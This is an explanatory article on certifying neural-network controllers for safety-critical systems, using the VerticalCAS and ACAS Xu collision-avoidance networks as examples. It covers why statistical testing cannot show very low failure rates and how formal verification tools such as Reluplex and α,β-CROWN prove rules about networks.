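# Certifying learned controllers for safety-critical planning under uncertainty

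## What is a learned controller, and what does certifying one mean?

A learned controller is a program that decides how a machine acts, and whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation instead of from rules written by a programmer. It is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by numbers called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. Researchers have trained such controllers to steer cars, fly drones and dock spacecraft. Where a wrong action can kill someone, an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration or its European counterpart, EASA, generally has to certify the product before it can be used, which means accepting that it meets the applicable safety requirements. The rules for certification were developed for hardware and hand-written software.

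### Two aircraft on converging paths

Commercial aircraft must carry a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, as *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) notes. The newest generation of these systems is a family called ACAS X. Because some ACAS X systems were not public, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presented VerticalCAS, a related system that is simpler and open source. Other researchers have since used it as a test problem.

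An aircraft, the ownship, carries VerticalCAS to prevent a near mid-air collision with an approaching aircraft, the intruder. Once a second, VerticalCAS issues an advisory to the ownship's pilot to climb, descend, or carry on. A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft are less than 100 ft apart vertically and less than 500 ft apart horizontally.

Five quantities make up the state of the encounter:

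- the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, $h$, from −8,000 to 8,000 ft
- the ownship's climb rate
- the intruder's climb rate
- the time $\tau$, from 40 seconds down to zero, until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation
- the advisory that the system issued a second ago

The countdown $\tau$ reduces the whole horizontal geometry to one number. When it reaches zero, only altitude keeps the aircraft apart. The state includes the previous advisory because abrupt or conflicting advice can confuse pilots, as *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) explains.

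There are nine advisories. The climb rates and minimum accelerations below come from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). The symbol $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, 32.2 ft/s².

| Advisory | Meaning | Required climb rate (ft/min) | Minimum acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| COC | Clear of conflict | any | none |
| DNC | Do not climb | 0 or below | g/4 |
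| DND | Do not descend | 0 or above | g/4 |
| DES1500 | Descend | −1,500 or below | g/4 |
| CL1500 | Climb | 1,500 or above | g/4 |
| SDES1500 | Strengthen descent | −1,500 or below | g/3 |
| SCL1500 | Strengthen climb | 1,500 or above | g/3 |
| SDES2500 | Strengthen descent | −2,500 or below | g/3 |
| SCL2500 | Strengthen climb | 2,500 or above | g/3 |

Suppose the ownship is climbing at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s, the intruder is flying level 500 ft above it, and $\tau$ is 20 seconds. If neither aircraft changes its vertical speed, they reach the same altitude when $\tau$ reaches zero. "Do not climb" is enough to prevent that. At g/4, the pilot levels off in about three seconds. The ownship climbs about 40 ft in that time and passes roughly 460 ft below the intruder.

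A policy, or controller, is a rule that maps the information available at each moment to an action. In VerticalCAS, it maps five numbers to one of nine advisories. The plant is the physical system under control, which here includes the pilot as well as the aircraft, since an advisory has no effect until the pilot moves the controls. The controller and plant form a closed loop because the advisory changes the climb rate, and so changes the altitude that the controller receives a second later. A planner chooses a course of action over several future steps. VerticalCAS does its planning in advance, on the ground, and the aircraft carries only the result. An automated car usually has an onboard planner that compares possible paths as the car drives.

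### From a decision problem to a network

To compute the policy, Julian and Kochenderfer modeled the encounter as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for a series of decisions with uncertain results. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the aircraft got there.

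In VerticalCAS the uncertainty is in the accelerations. The pilot and the intruder each have an allowed range of accelerations, and the model gives probability 0.5 to the middle of the range and 0.25 to each end, so each combination of state and advisory can lead to nine next states. The reward penalises near mid-air collisions. It also has smaller penalties for needless alerts, reversals of direction, and advisories that take the ownship through the intruder's altitude, because without them the best policy would be to alert all the time.

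The solution is a score $Q(s,a)$ for every state and advisory: the total reward to expect from issuing $a$ now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. All scores start at zero, and the computer repeatedly applies the Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes the sums converge. The penalty for a collision enters at $\tau = 0$, spreads to the states one second earlier that can lead there, then to the states before those, and so on back to 40 seconds. The policy issues whichever advisory has the highest score.

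On Julian and Kochenderfer's grid this gives more than 36 million states and a table of 1.22 GB, which is more than certified aircraft computers are built to handle. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) give 512 MB as the memory of a recent flight management computer, and put even a heavily thinned table for one real member of the ACAS X family at over 2 GB. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore trained nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, to reproduce the table's scores. Each has five hidden layers of 25 units and nine outputs. The training penalised overrating a wrong advisory at least 40 times as heavily as underrating it by the same amount, and penalised underrating the right one more heavily still, because these two errors can change which advisory is chosen.

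The networks take up 103 KB and pick the table's advisory 94.9% of the time. They are roughly 300 times smaller than a table covering the same inputs. The full table takes up 1.22 GB, about 12,000 times as much as the networks, but it covers 39 values of the intruder's climb rate. Julian and Kochenderfer left that variable out of the networks, assuming an intruder in level flight to simplify their analysis. The networks and table disagree in about one case in twenty, and we can't tell from the percentage alone whether this matters. Some disagreements will occur where two advisories score almost equally. Others could lead to further errors, because a wrong advisory moves the aircraft into a state it would not otherwise have reached.

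### When the state itself is uncertain

The table takes exact altitudes and climb rates as its input, and real sensors do not supply them. A partially observable Markov decision process adds this difficulty to the model. The controller never receives the state $s$, only an observation $o$, which arrives with probability $O(o \mid s',a)$ when the true new state is $s'$. What it can keep is a belief $b(s)$, a probability distribution over the possible true states. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

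$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\, \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'',a)\, \sum_{s} T(s'' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}.$$

The sum in the numerator uses the plant model to project the old belief one second forward. The factor $O$ then raises the weight of states that make the observation likely and lowers the weight of the rest, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one.

In an invented example, the ownship is level, the intruder is 300 ft above it, and 12 seconds remain. If the intruder is also level, there is no conflict, but if it is descending at 25 ft a second, the two will meet. The belief starts at 80% level and 20% descending, and the next altitude report is three times as likely from a descending aircraft as from a level one. If the intruder keeps the same vertical speed, that report raises the odds of a descent from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. A second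 report like it raises the odds to 9:4, a probability of 69%, but by then two seconds have passed.

Solving such a problem exactly is infeasible at this size, because a belief is a list of 36 million probabilities. A common shortcut, known as QMDP, keeps the table for the fully observed problem and picks the advisory with the highest average score, $\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$. Since a collision is penalised far more heavily than a needless alert, this can trigger an alert well before a descent becomes the more likely explanation. However, QMDP assumes that all uncertainty about the state will vanish after one step, so it never favours an action for the information it would bring. Published descriptions differ on whether VerticalCAS is a partially or fully observed model. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) describes its tables as the product of a partially observable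 process, but Julian and Kochenderfer set out a fully observed construction.

A controller can be wrong about the world for several reasons, and sensor noise is the one a belief handles best, provided that $O$ describes the sensors accurately.

Other agents are harder to model. VerticalCAS assumes that the intruder accelerates randomly, at no more than g/8, whatever the ownship does. A real pilot may see the ownship and react to it. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where people always went to the nearest robot. Real people did not, and this small mismatch had a huge effect on performance.

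The plant model can also be wrong. The VerticalCAS tables assume that the pilot responds at once. Julian and Kochenderfer found that with a three-second delay, the networks could keep reversing their advice until a near mid-air collision became possible. Hardware can also depart from its model. Some older Agility Robotics machines occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time, according to Understanding Robots.

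Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. If an intruder is climbing fast, the VerticalCAS networks still produce nine scores as usual. They have no input for the intruder's climb rate, so their output cannot show that the case lies outside their training. A Fauna Robotics walking robot coped with almost every floor until it encountered one very high-friction carpet. The usual defence is to write down an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and to keep the system inside it. Engineers can allow for noise, unusual intruders and slow pilots by widening the ranges in the model, but this causes more alerts and does not help with situations nobody thought to include.

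### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means showing, by proof or by test, that a system meets a written specification. For VerticalCAS, a specification might require the aircraft to be at least 100 ft apart vertically whenever $\tau$ is zero, for every starting altitude and every pilot response within stated limits. Julian and Kochenderfer proved a statement of this kind for an intruder in level flight. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) distinguishes such proofs from falsification, the search for a case that breaks the specification. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but failing to find one does not prove that the system meets the specification.

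Validation means showing that the specified system is adequate for its real use. A system that passes verification can still fail validation if its specification is wrong. The proof about VerticalCAS leaves open whether pilots respond within the stated limits, and whether they would start to ignore a system that alerts too often. Ignored alerts are a practical concern, since Christensen and colleagues report that the system now in service often raises false alerts and adds to the pilot's workload. Evidence on these questions has to come from pilots and flight data.

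Certification is the authority's formal decision about a particular product under particular rules. The decision draws on both kinds of evidence. In some industries, that evidence is presented in a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. VerticalCAS is a research model, so certification does not apply to it.

### Why tracing requirements to code breaks down

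Conventional software assurance relies on tracing code to requirements. In aviation, where the governing standard is DO-178C, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones, write code for those, and record which lines implement which requirement, so that a reviewer can follow the links in either direction. They then measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. Reviewers flag any line that serves no requirement or that no test has reached.

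If a programmer had written VerticalCAS by hand, the rule against needless reversals would be somewhere in the code, perhaps as a condition on the previous advisory. In the trained version, the code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and sets negative numbers to zero. The behaviour depends on about 26,000 weights, and no group of them corresponds to the rule about reversals. The same loop could run networks trained for an unrelated task, so a reviewer can trace every line and learn nothing about what the aircraft will do. Full code coverage is just as uninformative, because one or two tests will run every line. Retraining can also change every weight at once, whereas fixing one rule in handwritten code changes a few lines and leaves much of the old evidence valid.

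Christensen and colleagues describe the clash as one between development processes. Machine learning is iterative and driven by data, while standards such as DO-178C call for documents and fixed phases, each complete before the next begins. Developers have fitted learned components into the conventional process for a few functions, such as reading runway signs, but only up to level C on a scale where A is the most critical. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compares existing standards and guidelines with the objectives drafted for a new aviation standard on machine learning. Only three covered more than half of the objectives. Some shortfall was to be expected, since the objectives were the new standard's own, but the result suggests that little had been settled by then.

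Collision avoidance is unusual in that the score table can serve as a complete specification. Christensen and colleagues use this in what they call a Safety Net. They compare a network with the table at every grid point, store each point where the two disagree, and have the aircraft consult the stored list before the network. The combination then matches the table at every grid point by construction, though the check does not cover the space between the points. Most learned controllers have no such table. Networks are trained to steer from camera images, for example, because there is no exact list of the right steering angle for every possible image.

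### From a hundred neurons to a language model

The controllers that researchers can analyse most thoroughly are small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 test problems for verification tools, including VerticalCAS. The networks whose sizes are given range from 60 hidden neurons, for a cart on a spring, to 512, for docking a spacecraft. Some of the networks learned by imitating an existing controller and others by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward.

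According to Epoch AI, the default controller for robots that handle objects is now a robot foundation model, a far larger network that developers pretrain at scale and then adapt to the robot and the task.

General language models, which were not built for control, are the extreme case. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had such models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten tasks. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and then faced ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Performance varied widely by task. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package, but across all models only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry reached the washing machine.

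Speed is another limit. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds before each movement. VerticalCAS has to issue an advisory every second. In September 2026 three researchers connected general models to a real Toyota Corolla on a course of about 150 metres in a car park, with a person ready to brake. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second try and at about 1.5 km/h, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii au lăsat GPT-6 Astra, Grok și Claude să conducă o mașină*.

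It is not obvious what an authority would be certifying with controllers of this kind. The VerticalCAS policy is a fixed set of numbers. But Laurente-Ticong points out in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that a separate controller kept the robot balanced in the humanoid test, so the policy there consisted of that controller, the language model, and any notes and code the model had written during practice. Another round of practice would have produced different notes, and therefore a different policy.

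## Why can testing alone not show that failures are rare enough?

When reviewers cannot tell from a controller's code how it will behave, they can run it for a long time and count the failures. This works if failures are fairly common, but showing that a controller meets the failure rates expected of aircraft and cars would take anything from years to hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

### The rule of three

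Suppose a controller fails with the same small probability $p$ in every trial, where a trial is an hour of flight or a mile of driving, and that a failure in one trial has no bearing on the next. The probability of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A clean record is therefore evidence against large values of $p$, since it would have taken luck to get one. By convention, statisticians reject every $p$ that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

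$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is −2.996 and $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. So $n$ trials without a failure support a failure rate below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Drug safety staff use the same rule, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is 1 in 1,000.

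The 95% means that a controller whose failure rate exceeds the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this controller meets the limit. The 3 applies only when the test produces no failures. It rises to 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two.

| Failure rate to be shown | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one machine running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
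| 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

The bottom row is the figure most often quoted for catastrophic failures in airliners. It is less strict than it looks. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and that each aircraft has many critical systems. The 10⁻⁷ row is a plausible target for cars. At an average speed of 25 mph, it is a little over a third of the US road death rate.

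Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, calculates how many miles automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's automated cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

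Even safe cars could easily fail this test. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, and cars twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of causing none.

Showing an improvement takes much longer. If automated cars had a death rate 20% below the human one, a test with an 80% chance of detecting this would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, but a test of that length would miss the improvement half the time. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the distance needed, so detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles. These figures treat the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, but it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and allowing for such changes would lengthen the test.

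### Debugging and duplicate programs

Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example is a flight computer with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000. They note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

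One way to get by with less testing is to plot how the failure rate falls as developers fix each bug they find, then extrapolate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across six programs, the estimated wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

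The other idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and a fairly short test of each version would support that figure. Without independence, their combined failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and networks trained on the same data may well do so too.

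Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a program with $t$ failure-free hours behind it will survive another $s$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000 hours. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, testers would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours.

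### Hazards that nobody listed

Suppose that 100 different hazards each occur once in a billion hours, and that a controller fails at all of them. Its failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, but a test of 3 million hours has a 74% chance of including none of them. If one occurs during the test, the developers can correct how the controller handles it, but the other 99 remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data showing a similar pattern in some large software systems, where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

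Developers therefore also test on lists of dangerous situations, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van. This is far more efficient for the situations on the list, but however long the test runs, it never includes the unlisted hazards that still occur on the road. Developers could simulate a million encounters with intruders in level flight and learn nothing about how the VerticalCAS networks handle a climbing one.

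Testing a controller on a list of scenarios without seeing a failure puts an upper bound on its failure probability per scenario. Converting that bound into a failure rate per hour requires knowing how often each scenario occurs and how much of the total risk comes from situations not on the list. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) identifies estimating this remaining risk and deciding when to stop testing as open problems. In its models, neither scenario-based nor mileage-based testing was always better.

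Driving test miles can expose a vehicle to hazards that nobody has listed, if the driving resembles real use. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, contains a formula for the test distance that reduces to the rule of three at 95% confidence. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that the formula is valid only if the test covers enough of both the known and unknown hazardous scenarios, so developers have to justify their choice of routes as well as the distance.

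### Starting from earlier evidence

The most developed reply is that engineers already have evidence from design reviews, simulations and proofs before the first road test. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence in a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test. But when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and engineers rarely have grounds for choosing one shape over another.

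Conservative Bayesian inference avoids having to choose. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to the RAND problem. Their assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the car meets an engineering goal, a death rate of at most $\varepsilon$ per mile, and wants to show that the rate is below a weaker limit $p$. The least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. After $n$ miles without a death, the odds that the car is good are

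$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\, e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}.$$

In this example, $p$ is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and $\varepsilon$ is a hundredth of it. A final probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If $\theta$ is 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to grow by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles of driving instead of 275 million. If $\theta$ is 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

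Most of the reduction in test miles comes from the assessor's initial belief. An assessor who started at 95% confidence would need no test driving at all. The initial 90% confidence is in a rate of one death per 9 billion miles, and confirming that rate on the road, even for one earlier car, would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on the record of similar systems. That is reasonable for a circuit that only has to stop the car, but much weaker for the learned driving software, because nobody can expect such software to be free of faults, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes.

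This method also no longer reduces the required mileage if people die during the test. With 43 deaths, it needs 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, while the classical method needs 5 billion. If the same initial beliefs are scaled to an aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test still takes about 750 million hours. The method is most useful for modest targets. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles and a goal ten times stricter, an assessor who is initially 90% confident that the system meets the goal needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three.

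Another option is to release a system in stages and predict only a limited period of safe operation at each one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a million hours without failure give a 99% chance of no failure in the next 10,000 hours. Bishop and colleagues based a staged release of automated vehicles on a conservative version of this idea, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. A small fleet runs for a limited period, and if it has no failures, that record supports a longer prediction. This limits the early risk, but the public is exposed to the car while there is still little evidence that it is safe.

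### What is left after retraining

All of these calculations assume that the controller stays the same. In a message that Jones quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Lorenzo Strigini defended the RAND conclusion and said it assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. But developers regularly retrain learned controllers, and each retrained network is a new policy with its own unknown failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

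Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing a new version needs when an earlier version already has a good record. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show a death rate no higher than the human one under the beliefs above. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse than A, B needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The fleet of 100 cars drives 1.8 million miles a month, so even 19 million miles would take more than ten months. A developer who retrains every month would replace each version before its testing was finished.

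Surprisingly, B needs more miles than A did in the 80% case, because the assessor had a strong belief about A's design but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse. More driving in version A does not always help, because a very long clean record suggests that A is exceptionally safe, which makes it less likely that B is as good.

Changes in the surroundings have a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the same car moves from winter to summer, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Even then, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones.

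Steady improvement across earlier versions does not make up for too little testing of the latest one, because that version may break the trend. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that each software version needs some road testing, and this seems hard to avoid.

### Counting less severe events

Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a test of practical length could show that automated cars have them no more often than human drivers do. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, this would take 1.6 million miles without a crash for crashes, and 3.9 million miles without an injury for injuries.

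Crash rates are weak evidence about death rates. In the US figures for 2013, there were about 174 reported crashes per death. If an automated car halved the number of crashes but each crash was three times as likely to kill, it would cause 50% more deaths. This could happen if its rare failures were unlike human mistakes, for example if it failed to brake at high speed. Measuring the automated car's ratio of crashes to deaths requires observing deaths, and the test is too short to observe enough of them.

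Disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the software, are even more common. Zhao and colleagues advise against using them to measure safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly, and sometimes neither the driver nor the car detects a danger that happens to pass. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and watch less carefully, which can lower the count. A company under pressure to report few disengagements can tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

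Better records would help with some of this. Salako and Muhammad studied software that decides whether to override a car's planned action. They found that if the log records only that the software was wrong, not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger, even an analysis meant to be cautious can be dangerously optimistic. But recording the type of error is not always simple, because once the car has braked, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

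### Proving part of the system

A proof can cover infinitely many situations at once, which no test can do. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a proof may contain an error, although computer checking has since greatly reduced that risk. They also noted that a proof applies to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong even if the proof is correct.

Proving a small part of the system can still reduce the testing needed for the rest. Suppose a learned controller does something dangerous once in 100,000 hours, and a simple guard fails to stop it once in 10,000 such cases. Together they fail once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, the controller needs 300,000 hours of testing and the guard needs 30,000 dangerous cases. At one case per 100,000 hours, collecting that many real cases takes 3 billion hours, as long as testing the whole system. Proving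 the guard's failure rate instead would leave only the 300,000 hours of testing for the controller.

Engineers can create the dangerous cases in simulation or on a test track, but the result then depends on how closely those cases resemble real ones. A proof about the guard can replace the 30,000 cases if the real cases fit the proof's assumptions. The real cases come from the learned controller's mistakes. As Zhao and colleagues point out, these mistakes change as the controller evolves, so a guard can become less reliable even if it stays the same.

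## Can a neural network be proved to obey a rule for every input?

A computer can often prove that a trained network obeys a rule for every input in an infinite set, if the network's weights stay fixed and the rule is mathematically precise. The rule usually requires the output $f(x)$ to lie in a set $Y$ for every input $x$ in a set $X$. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, call such a rule static because it covers only one pass through the network, not how the machine it controls then responds.

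In VerticalCAS, $X$ could be the set of states in which both aircraft are level and the intruder is at least 5,000 ft higher, and $Y$ the set of nine-score lists in which "clear of conflict" scores highest. Proving the rule then means proving eight inequalities, one for each other advisory. Verification tools write each inequality as $F(x) > 0$, where $F$ is the score for "clear of conflict" minus the other advisory's score. They then calculate with whole ranges of inputs instead of testing states one at a time.

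### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has one input $x$, between −1 and 1, and two hidden units. Each unit computes ReLU($x$), which is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The output $y$ is the first unit minus the second, so it is always zero because both units have the same value. The rule is that $y$ must stay between −0.1 and 0.1, and a tool has to prove this from the weights.

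The simplest method is interval arithmetic. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the difference between two units lies between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the rule, because the calculation allows one unit to be 1 while the other is 0, without accounting for both units receiving the same $x$.

A better method keeps $x$ in the calculation. The graph of ReLU has a bend at zero, and the tool encloses it between two straight lines:

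$$\alpha x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph. To find how large $y$ can be, the tool uses the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second:

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - \alpha x \;=\; \frac12 + \left(\frac12 - \alpha\right)x.$$

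With $\alpha$ at 0 or 1, the right-hand side can reach 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the $x$ term disappears and the upper bound is 0.5. The same argument with the units swapped gives a lower bound of −0.5. Carrying intervals or lines through a network layer by layer is called bound propagation.

The tightest result that any choice of lines gives over the full range is −0.5 to 0.5, so the tool cuts the range at $x = 0$. Both units output 0 to the left of the cut and $x$ to the right, so their difference is exactly 0 in each half, which proves the rule. Branch and bound is the general version of this step. The tool calculates bounds, sets aside every piece of $X$ where they prove the rule, cuts the remaining pieces and tries again.

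Cutting the input range into pieces helps much more when the bounds are lines than when they are intervals. On the right half, interval arithmetic still gives a range of −1 to 1, and proving the rule with intervals would require cutting that half into at least ten pieces.

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses two standard terms to describe the guarantees of verification methods. A method is sound if every rule it reports as proved holds. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, because when the bounds are loose it can neither prove the rule nor confirm a violation. Adding branch and bound can make it complete, but the search may take impractically long.

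### The first proofs about a collision avoidance system

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved rules about prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Instead of climbs and descents, ACAS Xu advises weak or strong turns to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its table of more than 2 GB was replaced by 45 networks that take up less than 3 MB in total. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and a total of 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Earlier tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

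If we fix which ReLUs are active, meaning that their input is positive, the network becomes a linear function. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can then quickly find an input that breaks the rule or show that there is none. But a network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

Reluplex delays deciding whether each ReLU is active or inactive. It starts from trial values that may break some constraints, including values where a ReLU's output does not match its input, and repairs these violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into an active and an inactive case only after repairing it five times. Each split also tightens the bounds on other units, and splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve the rest without splitting them.

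| Rule | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two rules) | 42 each | proved for all | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | timed out |
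| Large vertical separation, last advisory "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

The violation in the last row was a real error. Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table, confirming a problem already seen in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network.

Another rule failed, this time because the rule itself was faulty. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, and 35 networks broke it. These networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable.

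The time needed depends heavily on the size of $X$. For one test point, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.01 on the network's scale. For changes of up to 0.1, it took four hours.

### α,β-CROWN

The leading tool today is α,β-CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a combination of linear bound propagation and branch and bound. The tool replaces each ReLU with the lines that bound it until it has a single linear function of the inputs that is never greater than $F$ on the box. The lowest value of this function on the box is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the function smaller. If that value is above zero, the tool has proved the rule for the box.

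The α in the name refers to the slopes of the lower lines, one for each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so in a large network the tool can adjust thousands of slopes together by gradient ascent, a step-by-step search for higher values. It can stop at any point and the bound will still be valid.

The β handles splits. When a network has only a few inputs, dividing the input box into smaller boxes works well. A small colour photograph has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would give $2^{3072}$ boxes, so the tool splits ReLUs into active and inactive cases instead.

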